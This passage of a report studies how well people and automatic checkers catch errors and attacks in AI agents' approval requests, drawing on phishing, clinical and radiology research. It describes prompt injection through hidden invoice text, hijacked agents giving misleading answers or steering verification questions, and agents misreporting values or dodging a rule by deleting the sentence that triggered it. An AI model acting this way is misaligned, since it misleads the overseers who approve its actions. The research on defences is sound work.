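| Ignored one of the papers entirely | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The experts were very good at finding errors of substance. When asked what a diffractive optic is, the AI gave a fluent explanation involving reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The expert pointed out that it works by diffraction, as its name indicates. Another expert had asked how a safety system performed in "nominal operation", meaning normal conditions, and noticed that the AI had answered about a crash instead.

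Yet only one of the ten experts noticed without prompting that the system had invented parts of a citation, and that was by chance, because the mistake was in the expert's own name. With the checklist, eight reported such errors by the researchers' count, though the researchers identify only five of them in the text. The experts could always check references to their own work, but they hadn't considered that these might be wrong.

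It is unclear how much the checklist helped, because everyone used it on a second reading, which might have turned up some of the errors anyway. The table also counts people who mentioned each type of error at least once, so it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught or how often they objected to something correct. The system used a small, older model that could run on the centre's own computers. Newer models probably invent fewer references, but that would also give people less reason to check.

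An AI system may make up page numbers for a paper it can summarise, which a human colleague would be unlikely to do. An expert who looks for the mistakes people make will therefore look in the wrong places. IT professionals didn't have a visible advantage in HAT-Lab either, even though they knew more about computers.

Expertise seems to help mainly by giving people expectations, so they notice when a wrong answer contradicts them. The scientists knew what their papers said, so they noticed when an answer got the science wrong or left out the main point. Participants in the teaching study could recognise a very bad rating more easily than a slightly bad one. But few people have any expectation about a page number, and it is hard to notice the absence of something one didn't expect to see.

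The finance manager would therefore probably question a balance of $40,000 for a supplier who usually bills her $400. She is less likely to notice a $40 credit note that the agent counted twice, or an invoice that it left out. She might also accept a plausible payment supported by an invoice number that doesn't exist, because her human assistants have never made one up. Routinely opening the invoices behind the five largest payments would take her a few minutes and wouldn't require her to understand why AI systems invent things.

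### From advice to approvals

All of these experts were judging advice, not approving actions, and that changes how far the results apply.

The physicians in Pakistan had the whole case in front of them, while an approval prompt may show only the name of a file, so in that respect the medical studies overestimate how well approvers would do. But an approver's task is also easier in one way, because approvers only have to refuse, while a doctor who saw through the bad advice but then chose a different wrong diagnosis would have counted as a failure. The very experienced radiologists' 45.5% accuracy is therefore not the share of wrong suggestions they caught, and they may well have doubted more of them than that.

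The consequences of missing an error also differ. In the teaching study, someone who overlooked a bad rating usually kept their own, so the bad one did no harm. When an agent asks the finance manager to approve a supplier payment, she has no answer of her own to fall back on, and if she misses an error and clicks "approve", the money goes out. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis often has later chances to correct it, and hospital software may check the resulting drug order before anyone carries it out.

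An approval process could protect the manager by having her make an independent judgement first. Before seeing the amount of a large payment, she could enter roughly how much she expects to owe, and the approval would stop if the two figures were far apart. She wouldn't need to do this for every invoice, and it would be pointless for suppliers she knows nothing about. It would also miss the $40 credit note, since a rough estimate can reveal only discrepancies larger than its margin of error.

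## Phishing email: what security specialists notice and what training adds

Phishing is deliberate deception, unlike the wrong advice in the experiments with pilots, doctors and teachers, which looked like an honest mistake. The sender pretends to be someone else so that the reader will click a link, give away a password or send money. Accountants, nurses and security specialists all receive such emails, so phishing is the best-studied case of specialists and other staff facing the same attack.

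An agent's approval prompt is like a phishing email in that both put a plausible request in front of a busy person, who usually gets far more genuine requests than harmful ones. The main difference is where the request comes from. A phishing email comes from a stranger, but the finance manager started the agent herself and expects requests from it. In a prompt injection, the stranger's message goes to the agent, and she sees only the resulting request. She also can't ignore it as she could a dubious email, because the agent is waiting for her answer.

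### How IT experts become suspicious

In *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had recognised in their own inboxes. The experts began by reading the email like any other, and noticed small discrepancies as they tried to work out how it related to the rest of their lives. In an account for IDM, Wash gives the example of someone who emails about something they would normally have mentioned in person first.

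These discrepancies made the experts uncomfortable, but the experts didn't yet think of fraud. They thought of phishing only when something else reminded them of it, usually a link that the sender wanted them to click. They looked for technical details that could settle the matter only after that reminder, and then deleted or reported the email.

The experts therefore used their technical knowledge late in the process. It would not have helped someone who noticed nothing odd, or who noticed something odd but thought of an innocent explanation. Wash asked only about successes, so the interviews can't show how often experts fail at these earlier stages. But they suggest one reason why IT professionals had no visible advantage in HAT-Lab. An overrated job candidate or an inflated fare doesn't look like an attack, so it may never have prompted them to use that knowledge.

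### What other people know about their own email

Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 people in the US with no technical background. Each described one suspicious email they remembered receiving.

Almost all of these emails (95%) had arrived unexpectedly, and 86% of people said the email seemed different from those they usually got. The features that stood out most often were a request to do something (76%), the topic (52%) and the links (44%). One person received an email claiming to be from a company their business worked for, and knew at once that it was fake because "we don't pay them". An accountant could catch a false invoice in the same way, but a security specialist would first need to know the two companies' relationship.

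People were less likely to make technical checks. About 36% looked more closely at the sender's address, but only 12% examined a link, and more than a third of those did so by clicking on it. About 18% asked someone else for an opinion, and 6% tried to phone the supposed sender. In *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash likewise found that non-experts rely on people they know to check emails.

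These figures don't show how many phishing emails people catch, because respondents could describe only attacks they had noticed. Another 315 people didn't take part because they couldn't remember a suspicious email. Respondents' average confidence in their decisions was 8.9 out of 10, but the researchers couldn't check whether they were right. At least one of the emails was genuine, which the recipient learned by phoning the company on a number they already had.

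Most people have little trouble noticing that an email is weird, according to Wash in Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021). They get plenty of weird emails that turn out to be real, and the hard part is remembering that phishing is a possible explanation. If so, IT experts and other people begin in much the same way, but the experts can investigate an email's technical details and may think of phishing sooner.

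### What each group could bring to an agent's request

The two studies used different methods and didn't give both groups the same emails. The last column of this table is an inference, because it applies their findings to agents.

| Knowledge | Who is more likely to have it | Possible use with an agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| What is normal in this work | Domain expert | Noticing that the auditor has never wanted individual invoices |
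| Whom to ask, and how to reach them | Domain expert | Phoning the auditor before a file goes out |
| How attacks work | Security specialist | Suspecting planted text when the agent suddenly needs a new website |
| How to read addresses, commands and logs | Security specialist | Finding out where a script sends data |

A domain expert's sense of what is normal probably helps less with an agent than with email. The finance manager has read thousands of emails from suppliers, but she may have supervised an agent for only a few weeks, so she knows much less about how it usually behaves.

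When she doubts an email, she can also phone the supposed sender on a number she already has. When she doubts an agent's request, asking the agent may not help, because an agent that has followed planted instructions may give a misleading answer. She would need to ask someone outside the task, such as the auditor or a colleague in IT. Few approval prompts make this easy, because most offer "Allow" and "Deny" but no way to send the question to someone else.

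### How many phishing emails specialists catch

Security specialists are far from perfect at recognising phishing, even when they know they are looking for it. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested 167 professional security analysts on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst sorted 25 emails, five of them malicious. The analysts had screenshots, the full text of each email, its attachments and pictures of the linked pages.

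The 52 analysts who worked without AI caught 79% of the malicious emails. They also wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones, so fewer than half of the emails they flagged were malicious. These rates give a d' of about 1.2, about the same as for volunteers using the plainest approval screen in the ledger study. But the tasks were very different, and all the harmless emails had already looked suspicious to an employee, so they were harder to clear than ordinary email. The payment scheme also encouraged analysts to flag doubtful emails, because they earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one.

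The analysts could not tell whether the original recipient had been expecting the email. That may be one reason for the many false alarms, since someone who knows a real supplier can more easily clear an unusual message from it. A specialist who reviews other people's agent requests would have the same difficulty.

Analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more malicious emails than other analysts. Bono suggests that junior analysts do more of this work, so recent practice may matter more than seniority.

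Another group of 56 analysts saw verdicts from Microsoft's AI agent, some of which Bono, who works for Microsoft, had changed to be wrong. When the AI called a malicious email "not malicious", analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the analysts without AI. He had told them that such verdicts were right 95% of the time, so giving them some weight was reasonable. Still, a short, reassuring explanation more than doubled the misses of professionals whose task was to find attacks. An agent's description of its own action could well have the same effect on a specialist who has to approve it.

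*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, reports somewhat better performance for human analysts. It estimates that they usually catch 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alerts, which corresponds to a d' of roughly 1.6 to 2.1. However, these figures come from unspecified "operational data", not an experiment.

The analysts' results can't be compared directly with how often ordinary staff click on simulated phishing emails, which employers send as a test, because staff can avoid an attack without recognising it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 such emails sent to the staff of a large US university. Staff clicked on the link in 12.5% of cases, so they avoided 87.5% of the attacks, a higher rate than the analysts achieved. But they reported only 5.6% of the emails and, in the campaigns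 that tracked opening, opened only about 35%. Most of the attacks they avoided were probably emails that they didn't read or had no time for. Ignoring a phishing email protects the reader even if she doesn't recognise the attack, but an approval prompt requires her to decide.

### Reviewers who were told to look for security flaws

Having the right knowledge helps little if a reviewer is thinking about something else. For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 software developers to review code with two security flaws. The code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log as part of an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some developers got no special instructions. The rest knew that the researchers were interested in security, and some of that group also had a checklist.

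| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that developers who knew to look for security problems had eight times the odds of finding a flaw. The share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, a very large effect for a short instruction. Adding a checklist to the instruction made no further significant difference, even when the checklist was tailored and contained little besides the relevant questions.

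The one developer who found the password in the log without any instruction worked at a bank that sent out warnings about this kind of mistake. Those who missed the password mostly said they had been thinking about other qualities of the code or had overlooked the line. For the outdated method, developers most often cited a lack of knowledge, and an instruction can't supply that knowledge.

While designing the experiment, the researchers also gave the review to two security engineers, each of whom found both flaws. Two people are too few to estimate a catch rate, and they knew that the review was about security. Still, specialists may do much better when the evidence is in front of them and they are looking for it.

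Everyone in the main experiment reviewed the same flawed code, so the results don't show how often the instruction would have made people object to safe code. For approvals, the experiment suggests asking one person a narrow security question about an important action, rather than expecting them to notice security problems while they check everything else. The finance manager could answer "Does this file contain anything the auditor didn't ask for?" if she could see the file. If she were asked to check for security problems in general, she would probably have to guess.

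### A training trial with 19,789 hospital staff

Companies mostly try to make employees more attentive to attacks through training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The trial covered 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and finance staff, over eight months in 2023. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, and the researchers used ten different emails.

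The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five groups of just under 4,000. Anyone who clicked on the link in a simulated attack saw one of these:

- **Control:** an error page that didn't mention phishing.
- **Generic static:** a page of general advice.
- **Generic interactive:** an example email with questions to answer.
- **Contextual static:** the email they had just clicked on, with its warning signs highlighted.
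- **Contextual interactive:** questions about that same email.

The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. With the ten emails weighted equally, the rates were about 12.0% for the trained groups and 13.8% for the control group. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but which email people received mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a vacation policy change. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

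The average understates the effect of training on people who receive it, because only people who clicked saw any. In the first months, most members of the "trained" groups had seen no training. Those who did see it paid little attention. Over half the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking again than others assigned to interactive training. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who completed the static training showed no such benefit. That is some evidence, but answering a series of questions takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so the interactive exercise may have selected more conscientious people. Among those assigned static pages, the odds of clicking again rose by 18.5% with each page completed.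 This may also be due to the people rather than the training, because only someone who keeps clicking can complete several pages.

The medical centre also required a yearly security course, so Ho and colleagues could see how long its effects lasted. People who had taken the course in the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, security quiz scores rose after training but fell back within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

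The records didn't include people's jobs, so the trial can't show whether IT staff did better than nurses. It also counted only clicks on fake emails, not how often training made people ignore genuine ones.

### Training that seemed to work

A year-long programme at 20 companies in one European group looks much more successful. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees in 2024. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The rate of unsafe actions, such as clicking a link or entering personal data, fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

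Mandatory training may well work better than a page that people can close, but the programme had no untrained group for comparison. The emails also changed over the year, and between 0% and 36% of people fell for them, depending on the template. Unusually convincing emails in January could explain some of the improvement, as could employees getting used to the monthly tests.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of those who fell for one email never fell for another, and they attribute this to the feedback. That percentage would be unremarkable even without training. If everyone had the average 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails, about 78% of those who fell for any would fall for only one.

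The results for new employees fit the idea that people detect phishing by knowing what is normal. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. They had all passed a security test before getting access to the companies' systems, but they may have lacked a sense of how the companies' real emails looked. The most successful template was a notification that someone had mentioned the reader in Jira, a program for managing work. If the same is true of agents, a new accountant would be a poor choice to approve their requests, even if she had recently completed security training.

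At a university studied by Hydari and colleagues, people who had clicked on one simulated phishing attack clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. Most of this gap was because some people are always more likely to click. They estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

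The increase largely disappeared when the page explained how the email had played on people's emotions or mental shortcuts and encouraged them to report such messages. Pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than those that didn't. These comparisons cover only 17 campaigns, each with its own email and page, so it is hard to tell which feature was responsible. Still, telling people exactly what to do is a sensible precaution. An office worker who doubts an agent's request can press "Deny" and send a screenshot to IT, even if she can't diagnose the problem.

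Quiz results need more caution. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports a pilot with university participants in which average scores were 93 after customised training, 85 after a commercial course and 82 without training. The untrained group's score suggests that most participants already knew the right answers. Employees at UC San Diego Health who had recently taken a course that taught such answers still clicked on phishing links.

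The benefit of training may come largely from the reminder. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which employees who received phishing training did no better afterwards than those who were only sent emails warning of consequences for future failures. This is consistent with the code review experiment, where a short instruction worked as well as the same instruction with a checklist.

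### Questions before approval

A comprehension gate is meant to make people think about the specific action they are approving. Before a person can approve a risky action, the system shows them questions about what it will change and what could go wrong. In a talk proposal, cybersecurity educator Rita Sabri describes adapting the idea from the short checks teachers use to see whether a class has understood.

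*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, outlines a pilot study in high school computer science classes. The study compares an ordinary confirmation, a gate where students predict what the action will do, and verification questions written by the agent. Some requests contain planted misbehaviour, such as a hidden change to a setting, a misleading summary or one action substituted for another. The study tracks how often students catch the misbehaviour and how often they flag clean requests, so it should produce both rates needed to calculate d'.

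Sabri has published the design but no results or sample size, and the poster isn't online. The talk proposal mentions "over 100 students", but that refers to the teaching techniques she has used, not the pilot. There is therefore no evidence yet that the questions help. The students are also learning to program, so even a good result might not apply to accountants.

The design addresses a weakness of the idea, which is that a hijacked agent that writes the questions could ask only about the harmless part of its request. The finance manager might correctly answer that the file is going to the auditor and then approve it without being asked what the file contains. Questions from a separate system would be safer, but she could answer them only if the screen showed her the file's contents. If the questions became predictable, she would probably learn to answer them as automatically as she now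 clicks "Allow".

### The EU AI Act's requirements for overseers

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them.

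These duties do not apply yet. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The finance manager's invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. An agent that ranks job applicants generally would, because the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. The recruiter who supervises it would need competence and training, but the Act sets no minimum catch rate. An employer could cite an annual course as evidence of training, although at UC San Diego Health, having recently taken one made no measurable difference to whether people clicked on phishing emails.

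The employer could test the recruiter's competence more directly by adding an overrated candidate to some of the agent's shortlists, leaving others unchanged, and seeing which ones she questions. Article 26 requires authority as well as training, so the employer would also have to let her reject a shortlist even when the vacancy is urgent and she can't yet prove that anything is wrong with it.

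## Automatic checks placed before the human approver

Approvers tend to miss steps that an agent left out, faults in commands they can't read, and harmful requests that follow dozens of harmless ones. Boredom doesn't affect software, which can also compare a request with records that the approval prompt leaves out. An automatic check can therefore settle some approval requests before a person sees them, as Anthropic's classifier does for commands. Most tests of such checks had no human approver or assumed a perfect one, so they are better evidence of how many requests would reach a person than of how well that person would judge them.

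### Planted errors in clinical work

Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders potassium for a patient without checking the latest blood test. The nurse who approves the order sees a plausible drug and dose, but the screen may not show that the agent skipped this check.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested which automatic checks notice such errors. The study started from 193 correct runs in a simulated patient-record system and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Three kinds of checker then examined the copies:

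- **Grader:** the benchmark's own scoring program, which relies on known solutions that a real hospital wouldn't have.
- **Rule checker:** a program with fixed rules, for example that the agent must look up a laboratory result before placing certain orders.
- **Judges:** six language models that read the agent's reasoning, its actions and the data it received, and decided whether the run contained an error.

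| Planted error | Cases | Grader caught | Rule checker caught | Majority of judges caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored a test result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped a required laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported a value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
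| Claimed an order it never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because the final order was still correct. The rule checker caught all 38 because it had a rule for this error, but it missed every wrong code, all of which the judges caught.

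Together, the rules and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the errors. One or the other caught every error in all categories but one, so the dozen or so that both missed must have been misreported values, such as a potassium level that differs from the record. A nurse with the record open can check a number like that in seconds, so checking them may be a good use of her time.

When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not distinguish correct runs from faulty ones, flagging 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help them overall, and it made them worse at spotting misreported values. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had identified a value that contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. Tuning a model for medicine did not guarantee better judgment. The medical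 model MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the five general models missed none.

Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, caught 85% of the errors and flagged 3% of the correct runs. Its d' was about 2.9, well above the 1.8 people achieved with the ledger screen, though the tasks were very different. Even so, Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to a real error.

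The 97% is probably higher than a hospital could expect, because the same researcher created both the rules and the planted errors. The false alarm rate of the combination is also unknown. A run counted as correct only if it had passed the rule checker, so the rules could not raise a false alarm. A separate check of 587 ordinary runs that the grader had accepted is somewhat reassuring. The rules flagged only nine, and in each the agent really had failed to look up a result.

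### Misleading documents in radiology

The errors Ghafouri planted mostly broke a rule or contradicted the record. Checking is harder when the record itself is misleading. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six agents write documents, such as summaries of findings, for 48 fictitious cases. For 43 of the cases, the researchers also made a version with a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

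With ordinary permissions only, 19.4% of runs ended with a severe error. Adding 11 fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, and adding a language model as a second checker reduced it to 13.2%. The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the total drop of about six points probably isn't.

In one example, a scan had revealed a blood clot in a patient's lung, and there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctors. The agent's summary listed the clot correctly but included a line from an earlier X-ray report saying that a different finding had been communicated. A reader could have concluded that the doctors already knew about the scan. A rule blocked the summary because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the line and asked for someone to tell the doctors about the clot in person.

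The rule depended only on which examination the report came from, so it could not have determined which lung had collapsed. A radiologist could determine that by looking at the image. With both layers of checking, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document still ended in a severe error. The agents had opened that document in 83% of such runs, whether or not an error followed, so they seem to have relied on it rather than overlooked it. Eminovic and colleagues also tried a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker for two of the agents, but it did not reduce errors further.

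About two thirds of the blocked actions would have done no harm. Because the agents could revise and resubmit their work, these false alarms didn't measurably reduce the number of tasks they completed. But the two checkers together produced about one block per run, and a hospital that sent each one to a doctor would soon have a new source of approval fatigue. In 24% of the runs with at least one justified block, a severe error still remained, for example because the agent deleted the sentence that had triggered the rule and resubmitted the rest.

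A checker can limit the damage from false alarms by blocking a command only when it is certain to be invalid. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that inspects commands before they run. One check tests whether the command is grammatical, and another tests whether the program it names exists. Together they caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. A third check, on the command's options, raised the catch rate to 95.8% but also flagged 10.0% of valid commands. Althoubi therefore suggests using the first two checks to block commands and the third only to warn the agent. None of the three assesses whether the command is a good idea, so a valid command to delete the wrong folder would pass.

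### Rules that follow the data

Planted text can mislead a model that checks the agent, but not data-flow rules, which ignore what a document says and track where it came from. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper co-authored by Microsoft researchers, describe a system that labels every piece of data in two ways, by whether its source is trusted and by who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result gets the stricter label:

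trusted + untrusted = untrusted

readers of the result = people who may read every input

Before a consequential action, such as a payment or an outgoing email, the system applies two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may act if it made the decision using only trusted content.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it.

A payment must satisfy the first rule. An email can go out if it satisfies either rule. Otherwise, the system blocks the action or asks the user.

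The finance manager's ledger could be labelled as trusted and readable by her, her assistant and the auditor. The invoices come from outsiders, so they are untrusted, and only she and her assistant may read them. A reconciliation made from both is therefore untrusted, and the auditor may not read it.

| Action | What the agent has read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the auditor that work has started | The manager's request | Goes ahead, because everything so far is trusted |
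| Email the reconciliation to the assistant | Ledger and invoices | Goes ahead, because the assistant may read both |
| Email the totals to the auditor | Ledger and invoices | Asks, because the auditor may not read the invoices |
| Pay a supplier | Ledger and invoices | Asks, because an outsider's document influenced the decision |

If an invoice contained hidden text telling the agent to email the ledger to a stranger, neither rule would allow the email, so the system would block it even if nobody had noticed the text.

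Kolluri and colleagues propose to measure this benefit by counting the actions that still need a person. Their first measure is the total number of approvals across all successfully completed tasks. In the example it is two, compared with four for an agent that asks about every consequential action. The second measure is:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

The invoice task would count towards TCR@2 but not TCR@0, which covers only tasks completed without any approval. The two measures should be read together, because an agent could reduce its approvals by completing fewer tasks. With o3-mini, now an old model, TCR@0 on a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks was 24.3% for an ordinary agent and 59.1% for one that knew the rules and planned around them.

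These figures assume that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules protect against attacks but not against an agent's own mistakes. The reconciliation could reach the assistant without an approval prompt and still count a credit note twice.

Their system lets the user vouch for an untrusted document, which it then treats as trusted. Vouching once for an email that lists ten tasks replaces ten separate approvals, but this feature depends heavily on the user's judgment. If the finance manager vouches for an invoice that contains an attacker's instructions in hidden white text, she gives those instructions the same standing as her own. The people in HAT-Lab rarely noticed planted instructions, so asking an office worker to vouch for a document is risky unless the screen also reveals hidden text.

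### Fewer prompts and more blocked work

A command is harder to label than an email because nobody can be sure in advance which files it will open. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each command in an isolated environment. The system records which files the command opens and which websites it contacts, and combines the labels of everything the command has read. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, but checks each network request before it leaves because nobody can take back data once it has been sent. If something breaks a rule, the user sees the affected files or the destination rather than just the text of the command.

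Kim and colleagues tested the system on 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar. They compared it with an agent that had to ask whenever its much simpler protection could not guarantee safety.

| | Simple protection | Data-flow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Tasks completed, with someone to approve exceptions | 96.1% | 88.2% |
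| Tasks completed, with nobody to approve them | 94.1% | 58.8% |

Without an approver, the simple protection let the agent do everything, and all 51 simulated attacks succeeded. The data-flow rules stopped all 40 attacks in the runs that used them. When an approver was available, the attack triggered the first prompt in 39 of 45 runs.

Removing harmless requests could also make a larger share of the approver's refusals justified. The approver in the earlier example, who caught three of five harmful requests, made only about one justified refusal in 34. If the rules cut the 995 harmless requests by the same proportion as in this study, about 170 would remain, and the same approver would refuse about 20 requests, three of them justifiably. The improvement might be smaller, because the remaining harmless requests would look more like attacks. Kim and colleagues simulated a perfect approver,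 and say they don't know whether the information their system provides would help real people decide.

The savings were also uneven. Tasks that used only trusted data needed no approvals. Tasks that combined private data with content from outsiders needed about 2.5 approvals each, and without an approver the agent completed only 6 of 27. The finance manager's work with invoices belongs in this second group.

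In the invoice example, the system prompts the approver about the totals because they inherit the label of the invoices, even if they reveal nothing confidential. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this "label creep". They simulated thousands of tasks in which several agents passed data to each other, and counted the steps that ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly or when only certain agents handled sensitive data. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely, so someone has to be able to lower a label. The simulation involved no real agents, so it can't show how much useful work a company would lose.

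The finance manager can judge well whether the auditor may see the totals. She is less likely to write the rules well. She knows who may read a ledger, but she would probably need help deciding which websites to trust or which system files to protect. Kim and colleagues note that complex rules are easy to get wrong. In the radiology study, half of the unnecessary blocks made by the rules alone came from a single rule, which rejected any claim about a task's status that no other rule covered.

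Writing rules once for a whole team would take less work per person. Wang and colleagues found that the programming tool Cursor lets an administrator decide whether an action is allowed, triggers a warning, requires extra verification or is forbidden. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about their agents and recommended that teams agree on which actions may go ahead, which need approval and who checks the effects. Only 20% of the developers in that survey logged or audited what their agents did, so many teams would have little evidence about whether their rules worked.

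### How often to ask during a long task

If an agent asks only at the end of a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Asking at every step wastes the user's time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses the points at which checking takes the least time overall. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next ask after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then:

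T(i, j) = C + P × T*(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + F(m) + R(m) + T*(m − 1)]

- C is the time it takes to confirm the work at step *j*.
- P is the probability that every step since *i* is correct.
- T*(j) is the expected time from step *j* to the end with the best choice of later checks.
- Q(m) is the probability that the first error is at step *m*, and Σ adds up the cases from *i* + 1 to *j*.
- D(m) is the time to find that error, F(m) the time to explain the correction, and R(m) the time the agent needs to redo the work from step *m* to step *j*.

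A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* with the lowest total at each point. In one five-step example, all the times are equal and the steps succeed with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. After the user confirms the first step, the program schedules further confirmations after steps two, three and five. It skips step four because the agent is more reliable by then.

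Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With checks at the recommended points, people took an average of 229 seconds per task, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The extra checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made people 4.5% slower when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

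The model minimises time and assumes that people recognise an error when they check. Once someone has confirmed a step, the model treats everything before it as correct. If the finance manager confirmed the invoice matching without noticing the double-counted credit note, the model would never prompt her to check it again. It also measures how serious a mistake is by the time needed to redo the work, which makes little sense for an email that has already gone out. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

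Fatigue is another reason not to send every action to the human approver. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse. When an automatic guard sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, the figure fell to 42%. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. Assuming a perfect start is also too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

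### Approvers who know there is a checker

People may check less once they know that software has already checked. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied this with people verifying facts in AI output. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Reassuring verdicts from Microsoft's agent misled security analysts in a similar way.

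Approvers can reasonably stop checking what software checks better. The danger is that they misunderstand what the software checked. A "Security checks passed" message could lead the finance manager to trust the figures, even though the data-flow rules don't check them. Showing her the credit note next to the two ledger entries that refer to it would be safer. The ledger screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* similarly links its statements to the recorded steps.

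### Sending each question to the right person

Some of the remaining decisions are about security and others are about the work itself, so one person need not make them all. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how software could route a decision by pausing the agent, sending the request to a chosen person, a more authorised agent or another approval process, and resuming only after it gets an answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the role that is responsible for each decision, listing what the reviewer has to establish, marking the claims that need expert judgment, and settling in advance where to send doubtful cases.

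In the invoice example, a security specialist could decide whether a script may contact a new website, while the finance manager decides whether the auditor may see the totals. Some requests would need both people. If the agent asked to upload the ledger to a new accounting service, the specialist would assess the service and the manager would decide whether it should have the data.

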